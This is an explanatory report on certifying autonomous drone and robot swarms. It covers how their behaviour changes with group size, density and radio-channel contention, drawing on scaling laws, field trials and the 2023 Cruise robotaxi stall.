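# Certifying autonomous multi-agent and swarm systems whose behaviour changes with scale

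## Swarms, multi-agent systems and certification

A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous machines or programs that act in the same environment and affect one another. Examples include delivery drones sharing airspace, warehouse robots, a city's robotaxis, and software agents working on the same files. A swarm is a multi-agent system whose collective behaviour comes mainly from local interactions, without central control. Certification is an authority's formal decision, based on evidence, that people may use a system under stated conditions.

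Authorities have certified single machines for decades. A group of machines is harder to certify because its owner can add members after testing, and the larger group may behave differently.

### Swarms and centrally run fleets

Most groups of robots have had a controller. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this traditional approach with the decentralised approach of swarm robotics. In a swarm, no machine holds a plan for the whole group, and each robot typically chooses its next action using its own sensor readings and, sometimes, messages from its neighbours.

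A drone light show looks like a swarm, but people usually program the drones' movements in advance. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) gives the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics, where the drones flew set patterns and did not interact at all. In February 2026 a Chinese company flew 22,580 drones at once over the city of Hefei, all run from a single computer, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

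The word "swarm" is used loosely, though. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), it implies machines that coordinate with each other across a shared network. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses it more broadly for any mix of software and hardware that lets one operator control many platforms.

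Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, trace the disagreement to what different people look at. When a light show draws a bird in the sky, engineers tend to call it a swarm because the coordination succeeded, while biologists and psychologists object to how the coordination came about. (Most people accept a flock of starlings. Most reject the 75,000 or so rubber ducks that float down the river in Chicago's annual Ducky Derby, even though the ducks flock rather well.)

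Their own proposal defines a swarm by the process that generates the group's behaviour. Their example is six agents circling a common centre. An observer can track the agents' positions and compute summary figures such as average speed and "circliness", which is the difference between the largest and smallest distances of any agent from the group's centre, divided by the smallest. If the average speed is above zero and the circliness is zero, the group is "milling". This criterion is exact, but it doesn't explain why the agents circle, because the observer cannot see their control rules. Each agent might be chasing the one ahead of it, or each might be playing back a stored path.

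This matters more for certification than the dispute over terminology. Both versions would pass the same trial with six agents. If a seventh is added, the chasing group may space itself out again or may break up, while the playback group needs a new path before the seventh agent can join. An authority that sees good behaviour at one group size can conclude little about another size unless it also knows what produces the behaviour.

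### Emergent behaviour, scale and density

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and that nobody programmed into any one agent. Flocking is the usual example. Every simulated bird follows the same three rules, which computer animators have used since the 1980s: it steers away from any neighbour that is too close, turns towards its neighbours' average heading, and moves towards their average position. Only birds within a fixed distance count as neighbours.

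Although none of the rules includes an instruction to form a flock, birds that start out scattered and pointing in random directions can gather into groups that travel together. This happens because each small turn makes the local headings more alike, and birds a little further away then adjust to those headings. If the distances or the strength of one rule are changed, the same program may produce a tight ball, a loose stream or no flock.

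Winfield and colleagues describe an emergent property in conventional engineering as a bug that someone must fix, but designers of swarms want emergent properties. Vega and Nowzari class flocks as "weak" emergence, meaning that the parts clearly give rise to the whole but how they do so is obscure. In a clock, by contrast, an engineer can follow the connection from each part to the whole. Mathematicians can prove some properties for groups of any size, so the view Vega and Nowzari report, that the only way to learn what an emergent system will do is to "press play and find out", is too strong as a general rule. Still, it explains why so much of the evidence about swarms comes from simulations and trials.

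Flocking also shows why scale and density need separate names. Scale is the number of agents operating at once, written N. Density is the number of agents per unit of space. Suppose N drones hover at random positions over one hectare (10,000 square metres), and each reacts to neighbours within 30 metres, a circle of about 2,800 square metres. Ignoring the edges of the field, a drone then has on average

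0.28 × (N − 1)

neighbours, which makes 2.5 when N is 10 and 28 when N is 100. Spread the hundred drones over ten hectares instead, and the average drops back to 2.8. Each drone now has about as much to react to as a drone in the group of ten, although the group is ten times larger. Other quantities grow with N whatever the area, such as the number of machines that one supervisor has to watch.

### What certification decides

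In US civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants approval in layers. The first is a type certificate, which approves the design of a "product", meaning an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. The manufacturer does much of the work. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases that the company and the agency share, starting with the company's briefing on the proposed aircraft and its intended use.

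A production certificate then allows the company to build duplicates, once the FAA finds that they will conform to the certified type (the statute is on OpenJurist). Finally, each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, an airworthiness approval means the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

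Test pilots fly a few early examples of a small passenger plane, and the results also apply to the thousandth copy because, as far as inspectors can establish, it is the same machine. The number of copies in service doesn't matter here, because a wing bears the same load whether ten or a thousand other planes are flying.

Planes can collide and they crowd runways, but air traffic controllers, pilots and airlines manage these interactions, and supervising them is separate from certifying aircraft. An older National Academies report notes that the FAA's certification branch is not responsible for overseeing pilots or airlines, which is the job of the agency's Flight Standards Service. Approval could therefore apply to one unit of a fixed design because people elsewhere in the system handled the interactions, whereas in a swarm the interactions are part of the product.

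In 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rule would limit fleet size under permits for lower-risk work (DLA Piper, 2025). The FAA sent the final text for government review in July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Limiting the size of an operator's fleet still falls short of assessing how the fleet behaves as a group.

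The evidence behind a certificate comes from activities whose names are easily confused. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether a system built to those requirements does what people need where they will use it. Testing, which means running the system and observing it, can serve either purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

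A system that seems to meet its requirements in simulation can still fall short in hardware. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 requirements covering details such as where to grip and how hard. Experiments on a physical testbed revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

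Another of their cases is a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its radio signal. The engineers listed the hazards, from flying too close to a wall up to fire or explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. Most of the work went into ensuring that the drone could retrace its path and land safely after a failure. Evidence came from laboratory experiments and from a simulator that models mines, the drone's controls and obstacles such as people. A safety case for the drone has to connect that evidence, step by step, to the claim that the drone is acceptably safe in a mine.

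If ten of these drones are in one tunnel and all lose their signal at the same moment, they turn round and fly back along overlapping paths, so a manoeuvre that protects a lone drone becomes a collision hazard. All the original evidence would still be true, but the argument concerned only one drone.

### Certifying a group that can grow

Speaking to reporters in 2019, Will Roper, then the US Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, asked how you certify drone swarming and "How do you test and evaluate it?" It was unclear even whether swarming was a weapons system in its own right, a feature of each aircraft, or a program that plugs into many kinds of aircraft.

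Roper had faced this difficulty in an earlier post, when he sought permission to release 100 small drones from fighter jets. The leadership agreed but wanted a flight plan for each drone. There were none, because the drones would work out their own paths. Roper could instead offer to draw a box and make sure the drones stayed inside it. The box was an operating limit, a measurable condition outside which an approval does not apply. It restricted where the drones could go but didn't specify what they would do there.

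Winfield and colleagues build on ten questions that the swarm roboticists Hunt and Hauert wrote for judging a robot swarm. Three concern the individual robot: whether it can cause physical harm, whether its behaviour can make the operation unsafe, and whether someone can hack it. The other seven concern the swarm, including whether its emergent behaviour can hurt people and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. Certifying a single drone design could answer the first three questions but would leave most of the other seven unanswered.

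This matters because developers mostly do not test their groups at full size. Ukrainian units use software from Swarmer that lets drones coordinate strikes among themselves under a human operator. Operations typically involved three drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some units had launched eight at once, tests had reached 25, and the company was preparing a test of 100. *Drone Swarms Go to War* gives the software's design capacity as 690 drones, nearly 28 times the largest test and 230 times the usual mission. In March 2026, DroneXL (2026) put Swarmer's capacity at 20 or more drones per operator, with lower numbers in practice.

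According to a 2026 RUSI commentary, nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, count more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's software since April 2024 in *NATO Drones*. They don't give group sizes, so both statements can be true if most of those missions used only a handful of drones.

Public demonstrations have often been just as small. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a formation of ten quadcopters. DefenseScoop reports that a January 2026 exercise in Florida, which US officials presented as the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil, used four drones, one of which guided the other three. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped to run the exercise, expects that commanders may one day face swarms of hundreds or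 more. He says the problem of handling such numbers "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint".

Larger figures need careful interpretation. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) cites state television for the Chinese military's claim that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones in a test. At a demonstration in Kansas in May 2026, the hosts highlighted a vendor's ability to coordinate up to 1,000 small drones with one operator, but *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms* (Root, 2026) does not report how many flew.

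Light shows fly by far the largest groups of drones, with a record of 33,615 in May 2026. The organisers mention "distributed control" in the Guinness World Records entry *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*, but this does not establish that the drones reacted to their neighbours. In the laboratory, Harvard researchers ran a decentralised group of 1,024 small ground robots in 2014.

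There is pressure to use larger groups. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Chinese state electronics firm describes China as moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. An authority that approved a group of 690 drones on the basis of trials with 25 would be extrapolating from the behaviour of a small group to that of a much larger one. It could instead approve the system in steps, using the evidence from each size to justify the next. Each step would still be an extrapolation, though a smaller one, and a group's behaviour need not change gradually as it grows.

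## How behaviour changes with the number of agents

A property of a group is scale-dependent if it changes with N, the number of agents, while everything else stays the same. The property might be how many parcels the group delivers in an hour, how long it takes to search a field, or how often two members come too close. One group has many such properties, and they may change in different ways.

### Four forms of scale dependence

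Gain is proportional when twice as many agents do twice as much, which can happen when they work independently. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes experiments by Sugawara and coworkers in which robots collected pucks and carried them to a home base. When the robots did not signal to one another, the time they needed was inversely proportional to their number.

Groups that vote typically gain less accuracy from each added member. In *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025) simulated robots that drive over black and white tiles and vote on which colour is more common. On a randomly tiled floor with a 52% majority colour, a single robot was right about 60% of the time. If the robots' errors are independent, a majority vote of nine is right about 74% of the time, and a vote of 29 about 87%. The first eight extra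 robots add 14 percentage points, and the next twenty add only 13. Simulated groups of 1 to 29 robots closely matched these calculated gains, as long as the robots could pass through one another.

With solid robots, accuracy followed the third form, rising until there were about 10 to 15 robots and then falling. A robot that meets another turns on the spot until its way is clear, and it collects no new samples while it turns.

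The fourth is a sudden change at a threshold. Ijspeert and colleagues had groups of two to six small robots pull four sticks out of the ground. Each stick takes two robots. One lifts it halfway and waits for another to finish, so a lone robot achieves nothing. There is a less obvious threshold if the robots wait indefinitely. Three robots will eventually each be holding a stick, with none free to help, and work stops for good. With five robots, at least one is always free. A trial with five would never reveal the standstill, but losing two robots in service could cause it, so some groups need a minimum size as well as a maximum.

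A single system can pass through several of these forms. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives an example in which 5 robots collect 9 items in 500 seconds and 10 robots collect 18. After that the gains shrink, with 20 robots collecting 29 items and 100 collecting 74. With 150 robots the total drops to 69, whereas a linear extrapolation from the two smallest groups would give 270.

### Separating N from density, mixture and task

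Adding agents to a fixed area raises density as well as the number of agents (N), so a trial cannot show which of the two caused a change in behaviour. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, keep the area constant in their model, so their curves combine both effects. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) instead holds density constant while N becomes large. Under those conditions, a simple linear model of how foraging robots get in each other's way agreed closely with experiments.

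The mix of agent types matters because N is only the total number of agents. OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aimed to field up to 250 air and ground vehicles in mock towns. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe how one team set a safety distance of 1 metre around each drone and 3 metres around each ground robot. At launch, drones therefore had to be at least 2 metres apart and ground robots at least 6 metres apart, so adding ten ground robots takes up much more of a launch area than adding ten drones.

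The effect of adding agents also depends on the size of the task. A large group that shares 20 pucks soon runs out of pucks. Hamann and Reina compare two laws from computer engineering that address this. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from extra processors, because part of the work has to happen in sequence. Under Gustafson's law, the sequential part matters less as the system grows, and the speed-up has no ceiling. Robots can even achieve more than proportional gains on a fixed task. For example, three robots that link together can cross a gap that one robot cannot. If the gap widened with the size of the team, no team would cross it. Anyone comparing ten delivery drones with a hundred needs to state whether the number of deliveries also went up tenfold.

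### The universal scalability law

Neil Gunther proposed the universal scalability law in 1993 for computer systems, and roboticists have since borrowed it:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the group's output as a multiple of one agent's. The coefficient a measures contention, the time that agents lose queueing for something they share, such as a doorway or a charging point. The coefficient b measures coordination overhead, and it multiplies N(N − 1) because each agent may have to take account of all the others. If a and b are both zero, C(N) grows in proportion to N. If only b is zero, it levels off at 1/a. If b is positive, it peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) and then declines.

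The table shows what three pairs of values predict.

| N | a = 0.02, b = 0 | a = 0.025, b = 0 | a = 0.02, b = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| 44 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 28.8 | 12.6 |

The two columns with a = 0.02 differ by less than 4% at ten agents. A trial could hardly detect this, since a gust of wind might cause a difference that large. At a hundred agents, one prediction is more than two and a half times the other. With b = 0.0005, the peak comes near N = 44, and by N = 100 the group achieves no more than twenty agents would.

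Repeating the trial at ten agents, however precisely, could not distinguish the middle column from the right-hand one. The middle column has slightly more queueing and no coordination overhead, but the two match exactly at N = 10 because adding 0.005 to a has the same effect there as adding 0.0005 to b. By 30 agents they differ by 14%, so trials at several sizes can distinguish them.

The law is easy to fit to robots, but extending the fitted curve to larger groups is less reliable. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues fitted it to their solid robots, adding a constant to convert output into accuracy, with a typical error of 2 to 3 percentage points. For the floor with a 52% majority colour, their fitted values put the peak at 13 robots, which is plausible. At 500 robots, the same values give an accuracy of about 31%, worse than tossing a coin. The researchers call the extended curves pessimistic,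 since accuracy in the simulations declined only slowly, apparently because robots cleared their jams quickly. The extended curves err on the side of caution here, but the method doesn't guarantee that they always will.

Hamann and Reina object that such laws match the shape of a curve without explaining it. Their alternative model starts from individual agents, each working alone, interacting with others or blocked. Agents that are interacting or blocked draw more agents into the same condition. For one particular choice of rates, and with an approximation, this produces almost the same formula as Gunther's, with b equal to a². If a, the contention, were 0.02, b would be 0.0004 and the peak would be at 50 agents. An engineer who had confirmed that mechanism could predict the decline from trials too small to show it. However, the model assumes that any two agents are equally likely to meet,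 which is not true of robots that all carry things to the same place.

### Physical crowding

Lerman and Galstyan modelled robots that collect pucks and take them to a home area at the edge of an arena. When two robots come within sensing distance, they stop, turn through a random angle and move on. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* compares the model with simulations of one to ten robots and 20 pucks. As the group grew, the time needed to collect the pucks first fell and then rose. Output per robot fell with each robot added, even while the group as a whole was still getting faster. Encounters also took longer in larger groups, because a robot often needed several turns to get clear.

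*Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) fits a different formula to these foraging results, multiplying a cooperation term that grows with N by an interference term that shrinks exponentially. This formula can match the same rise and fall as Gunther's law, but it drops much faster far beyond the peak, so a good fit to ten robots does not even show which formula to use for larger swarms.

Sugawara's robots did the same kind of job, and their performance rose in proportion to their number. This is probably because their home base was in the middle of the arena, where they could approach from all sides and crowding was milder. If so, moving the base can change how performance scales, without any change to the robots or their number.

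The OFFSET team faced crowding before takeoff. It planned for 240 vehicles in the final exercise, but at its own safety distances only 130 fitted into the launch area at the first site it considered, and 206 at the site eventually chosen. Brown and Adams simulated launches of 60 drones, with each group of five bound for a different building. Spacing the drones up to 5 metres apart, instead of 2, reduced the total time they spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves often helped too, but adding more waves sometimes made matters worse.

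The number of separate blockages was a misleading measure. At the second site, the tightest spacing caused the worst jams but the fewest separate blockages, because trapped drones never got far enough to run into new obstructions. An inspector who counted blockages would have rated the most congested layout as the best.

During one shift of the real exercise, the team deployed 74 vehicles. Most blockages lasted under 30 seconds, and simulations of the same plan produced blockages with similar timing and duration. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces crowding at roughly that size. It doesn't show how crowding changes with the number of drones, because the experiments kept that number fixed and varied spacing and launch waves.

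### Fitted laws for simulated drone swarms

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, looked for such curves in three simulated missions. They varied the number of agents along with features such as speed, sensor range and weapon range, then searched for a combination of these quantities that would place all the results on one curve.

In the search mission, 4 to 20 underwater vehicles divide up an area and scan it, while random failures or threats destroy some of them. Whatever a lost vehicle has found is lost too, unless it has shared its data with a neighbour. The percentage of the area covered depended on a single number, which the researchers call the effective swarm size:

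V × R × (N − 1) / (λ × A)

V is the vehicles' speed, R their sensor range, λ the rate of losses and A the area. When vehicles could communicate, coverage came close to 100% once the formula's value reached 1. Without communication, the value (with N in place of N − 1) had to exceed 10. A limit on N does little by itself, because halving the sensor range roughly cancels a doubling of the fleet. An approval for 20 vehicles would therefore also have to fix the sensors, the speed, the area and the expected losses.

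The second mission is a battle between 50 to 100 attackers and up to 400 defenders. The number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers, but only as the 0.6 power of the attackers' relative rate of fire. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the effective size of the attacking swarm jumped by a factor of 10 to 100, even though every weapon in the simulation weakens smoothly with distance.

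In the third mission, 24, 32 or 48 defenders chase targets that scatter in all directions. The total time grows more slowly than the number of targets up to a break point, then grows in proportion to it. The break point rose as the 3/2 power of the number of defenders, so doubling the defenders nearly tripled the number of targets at which it occurred.

Clark and colleagues then replaced the pursuit software with a program that plans optimal paths. In one engagement, the new program needed five defenders where the original had used ten. Their preliminary results suggest that eight times as many targets would require only twice as many defenders, instead of four times as many. For a certifier, this suggests that a software update can invalidate a scaling curve even if the vehicles stay the same.

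The researchers do not claim that their exponents hold beyond these particular models. They did not check the models against hardware, and they left the effects of lost, delayed and limited radio messages for future work.

### Where performance held up

Some groups grow without trouble. Sugawara's robots did, as did the voting robots that could pass through one another. In Clark's search mission, the communicating vehicles covered steadily more ground as their number rose to 20, until almost none was left to cover. The constant-density foraging experiments also suggest this, since interference stayed predictable at large N.

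*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a person to give a swarm the same command however many robots it has. The operator draws the areas of interest on a touchscreen, and each robot works out where to go, taking account of where the others have been. The researchers demonstrated this with up to 50 simulated agents and with a smaller team in the field, and they report that performance declined gracefully as agents dropped out. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that deliveries continued, but more slowly, when they disabled some of their simulated foraging robots.

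These results are evidence that larger groups do not necessarily go wrong. However, most of them come from settings that limit crowding, and a command that stays the same does not prove that the swarm remains safe or easy to supervise. Fifty agents is also far fewer than Swarmer's drone software is designed to handle.

### What extrapolation assumes

An authority that approves a hundred drones on the evidence of ten relies on four premises:

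1. The ten drones represent the design that will fly as a hundred.
2. The property that matters varies with N in a known way.
3. The radio channel, the operators and any shared services grow in step with the group.
4. Failures stay independent of one another.

If one of them is false, the conclusion does not follow, however well the trial went.

To show that the tested group is representative, the developer needs to record everything that might differ: vehicle types and their proportions, software version, density, task and layout. The proportions can easily change from what was planned. The OFFSET team planned for one ground robot in every six vehicles, but ground robots made up nearly one in four of the 183 vehicles it finally assembled, and they took up the most room.

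Establishing how a property varies with the number of agents requires trials at several sizes and a tested explanation of the mechanism. It also requires choosing the right property, since output, for example, is a poor guide to collisions. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If every pair in a fixed airspace has the same small chance of a near miss, increasing the fleet from ten drones to a hundred causes 110 times as many near misses, even though deliveries may also increase.

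Shared resources often do not grow as agents are added. The OFFSET vehicles communicated through a single mobile-network base station and answered to one human commander, so adding vehicles would not have increased the bandwidth or the attention the commander could give. The evidence for this premise is an inventory of everything the agents share, listing the load that engineers measured on each resource at each group size and the load at which it fails.

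Tests of a small group can't easily show that failures are independent, because failures are rare. Suppose each drone has a 1% chance of failing on any flight. A hundred flights with ten drones would produce about ten failures, and probably no flight with more than one. Engineers could learn almost nothing from that record about whether a single cause could bring down thirty drones together. They have to look for such causes in the design by tracing the parts, software and signals that all the drones depend on, and then test the group by disabling one of these, such as satellite navigation, for every drone at once.

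## Communication contention

Communication contention is the competition among a group's members for airtime on a shared radio channel, which delays or destroys messages as the load rises. Drones that fly close together typically broadcast their position, speed and heading many times a second. *DCP and VarDis* (2024), a network design for drone swarms, borrows this practice from road vehicles. *Secure Multi-hop Telemetry Broadcasts for UAV Swarm Communication* (Rotta and Mykytyn, 2024) calls such exchanges the foundation of formation flight and collision avoidance, but adds that they are hard to keep reliable when every member has to hear every other. Each message is short, but it takes up airtime that nearby drones cannot use, and adding members does not widen the channel.

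### How a channel fills

Many of these radios share a channel roughly as Wi-Fi does. Before transmitting, a radio checks whether the channel is busy. If it is, the radio waits for the channel to clear, then waits a short random time so that the waiting radios don't all start together. Sometimes two start together anyway, and their signals garble each other. Signals can also garble each other at a drone that is between two senders and in range of both, when the senders are too far apart to detect each other.

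When a message has a single addressee, the receiving radio acknowledges it. If the sender gets no acknowledgement, it sends the message again, which adds traffic to a crowded channel. Receivers usually do not acknowledge broadcasts, so the sender does not resend a lost position report, and its neighbours keep using the previous one.

Suppose each agent sends ten 200-byte messages a second, which is 16,000 bits a second, and the channel has 1 Mbit/s of usable capacity. Ten agents then use 16% of it, and about 62 fill it. The delay rises unevenly between 10 and 62 agents. The table gives the average time from when a message is ready until it has been sent, assuming that messages become ready at random moments and the agents take perfect turns.

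| Agents | Share of channel used | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1.8 ms |
| 30 | 48% | 2.3 ms |
| 50 | 80% | 4.8 ms |
| 60 | 96% | 21 ms |
| 62 | 99% | 101 ms |

Going from 10 agents to 50 adds 3 milliseconds of delay, which would show up in few trials. Going from 50 to 62 adds nearly 100 milliseconds more. With 63, the agents produce messages faster than the channel can carry them, and the queue grows until the radios start to discard messages.

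Real radios do worse than this because they don't take perfect turns. In the extreme case, they transmit without checking the channel. Each message lasts 1.6 milliseconds, so it collides with any other that starts within 1.6 milliseconds of it. Every other agent therefore has a 3.2% chance of colliding with a given message. The share of messages that survive falls from 75% with ten agents to 14% with 62.

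Relaying uses up the channel much sooner. If every agent repeats every message once for members that missed it, a group of N agents makes N transmissions for each message, and the load grows with the square of N. Seven agents use 78% of the channel, and eight slightly exceed its capacity. Most networks relay more selectively, but each hop still uses airtime. In a 2026 simulation note, the network-software company TETCOS gives an average path of three to five hops for a group of 15 radios. A 12 Mbit/s channel would then carry only 2.4 to 4 Mbit/s of distinct traffic.

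Messages also go missing when the channel is nearly empty. Two drones that fly too far apart lose contact because the signal fades, a jammer outside the group causes losses however little the group transmits, and a broken antenna cuts off one drone regardless of what the others do. But losses from contention fall when the drones send less. Engineers can test for contention by halving the message rate while keeping every drone in place. If a larger share of the messages then arrives, contention caused at least some of the losses.

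### The Gupta and Kumar result

A message for a single recipient can pass along a chain of relays while agents elsewhere use the same channel. In *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, Gupta and Kumar (2000) calculated the most traffic such a network can carry. Their model places n identical, stationary nodes at random in a region. Each node sends to a randomly chosen destination, so a typical message must cross a good part of the region. All nodes transmit at W bits per second with the same range, and a perfect scheduler that knows every position and every message decides when each node transmits.

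The result comes from a trade-off over the range, r. To travel a distance L, a message needs at least L/r hops, so a short range means more relaying. But a transmission also forces other nodes to stay silent over an area proportional to r². Doubling the range halves the number of hops and quadruples the silenced area, so on balance a short range is better. It cannot shrink indefinitely, though. In a region of area 1, once r falls below roughly √(log n / n), some nodes lose contact with the rest. At about that range, the throughput available to each node is proportional to

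W / √(n log n)

By this formula, going from 10 nodes to 100 cuts each node's rate to about 22% of what it was, so the network carries only 2.2 times as much traffic. These figures are rough, because the formula describes large networks. In this model, splitting the channel into subchannels doesn't help, and neither does spreading the nodes over a wider area, since they then need a longer range to stay connected. Extra relays help very little, since by Gupta and Kumar's calculation 100 active nodes would need about 4,500 of them to raise their rates fivefold.

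Drones that move and lack a perfect scheduler can only do worse than this limit. Özgür, Lévêque and Tse (2007) later found a way past it in theory, by having nodes transmit together like the elements of one large antenna. According to TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks*, total throughput can then grow in proportion to the number of nodes. This requires much closer coordination between radios than simple position broadcasts do.

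Position reports that must reach the whole group scale worse than messages with one destination. The network's total capacity for them stops growing with the number of nodes, n, so each node's share falls in proportion to 1/n.

### The 50-aircraft flight

The best public measurements come from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, which flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once on 27 August 2015, five weeks after it had flown 30. The aircraft flew in two groups of 25, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). Each broadcast its position ten times a second and its status twice a second, for a total of 600 messages a second. Pospischil (2017) reported in *Multihop Routing of Telemetry Data in Drone Swarms* that the aircraft did not relay messages, but expected that more widely spread swarms would need to.

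Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016), in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, recorded how many position messages each aircraft received from each of the others. While all the aircraft were on the ground, typically 6 to 10 of the ten messages sent each second arrived. Once 25 were flying, almost nothing got through between the air and the ground. With all 50 in the air, reception was worse between the two groups than within them, and Chung and colleagues think distance was probably the cause.

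Contention may explain some of the losses on the ground, where the aircraft were close together, but they were also transmitting at a tenth of the power they used in flight. Chung and colleagues report no run with a lower message rate, or with fewer aircraft in the same positions, so their figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The flight shows that a group of 50 aircraft can work with a lossy network, but not how close the channel was to capacity.

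Other researchers at the school did treat contention as a threat. In *DTN Routing Protocols for Drone Swarm Telemetry*, Brown and Rohrer (2018) warn that simultaneous telemetry from many drones can overwhelm a channel. They had earlier seen that message-relaying protocols could make this worse by flooding the network with their own control packets.

### What late messages do to a group

Long gaps between messages are more dangerous than an occasional lost message, which does little harm when another follows a tenth of a second later. Larger groups have more of these gaps even if the loss rate stays the same. Suppose every link independently loses 40% of its messages, the highest of the typical rates on the ground. The chance of hearing nothing from a particular neighbour for a whole second is then 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10,000. Such a gap occurs a little more than once every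 two minutes among ten aircraft, which have 90 one-way links, and about every four seconds among fifty, which have 2,450. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more frequent.

The school's aircraft cruise at 18 metres per second, so a position one second old is off by 18 metres. Software on each aircraft corrects for this by assuming that a neighbour has kept its last known course and speed, which works as long as the neighbour flies straight. If the neighbour banks at 30 degrees just after its last message, the estimate is off by about 3 metres after one second and about 25 metres after three.

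This was not in itself a collision risk in the 50-aircraft flight, because each aircraft in a group had its own altitude slot, 15 metres from the next. A swarm that relies on exchanged positions to avoid collisions has to leave wider gaps as those positions get older.

Late messages also disrupt task assignment. If one drone claims a target but its message is still waiting for the channel, a second drone's software still lists the target as free. The second drone sets off too, and another target may be left with no drone. *Swarm Relays* describes a method of assigning robots to tasks and notes that more than one robot could win the same election when packet loss is extreme.

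The way the naval school's aircraft chose leaders has the same weakness. Each followed the highest member of its group according to its own record of the others' positions, so two aircraft with different records could follow different leaders. Davis, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments*, say that poor communications have held back behaviours that need this kind of deliberate coordination. They propose two algorithms that share information reliably across a large swarm even when messages are lost.

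### The Service Academies Swarm Challenge

In April 2017, students from three US military academies fought mock air battles with swarms over a base in California. Before the event, no team had flown more than four aircraft at once. In the final, 60 were in the air, with 25 competing and five in reserve on each side. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) reports that so many aircraft pushed the experimental network to its limit, and that both teams found it harder to issue commands and change tactics. *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, from Georgia Tech, whose engineers supported the event, also reports that the competition stretched the wireless networks.

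Neither account gives message rates, delays or losses, so it isn't clear how many aircraft were flying when the trouble began. The difficulty with commands is still worrying, because if an order to stop travels over the same channel as the position reports, it is most likely to arrive late when the most aircraft are flying. The naval school's aircraft carried two other radios, reserved for debugging and emergency override, but these reached aircraft individually, so an operator would need time to recall all 50 that way.

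A swarm can also be designed to need fewer messages. In the Challenge, the "Greedy Shooter" tactic sent each aircraft after the nearest enemy without coordinating with other aircraft. This removes a step that contention could delay, but several aircraft may chase the same enemy. Georgia Tech reports a 50% success rate for this tactic in simulation.

Independent measurements on larger groups are scarce. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Meshmerize whitepaper explores predictable drone networking at scale* reports a networking company's figures for a deployment of more than 50 drones. Each drone used about 200 kbit/s to broadcast its location five times a second, and the network also carried five video streams of 2.5 Mbit/s each. The total is at least 22 Mbit/s before any relaying. If the vendor's figures are right, a wider channel can serve a group of this size, but the figures do not show whether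 it could serve 500 drones.

### The Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco

Contention can also come from outside the group. On 11 August 2023, the day after California's utilities regulator let Cruise expand its robotaxi service in San Francisco, about ten of its cars stalled in the narrow streets of the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a large music festival more than four miles away, which it said "posed wireless bandwidth constraints causing delayed connectivity to our vehicles" (Fortune, 2023).

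Within days Cruise changed its account. According to the new version, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a pedestrian deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for guidance from a remote advisor. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. Limited bandwidth slowed the advisors' help to several cars, which took about 15 minutes to start moving again.

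On this account, network load prolonged the stoppage but did not start it. Both accounts come from Cruise. In a filing that asked the regulator to reconsider, San Francisco (2023) said that Cruise had "backtracked" without further explanation and that either cause was a concern.

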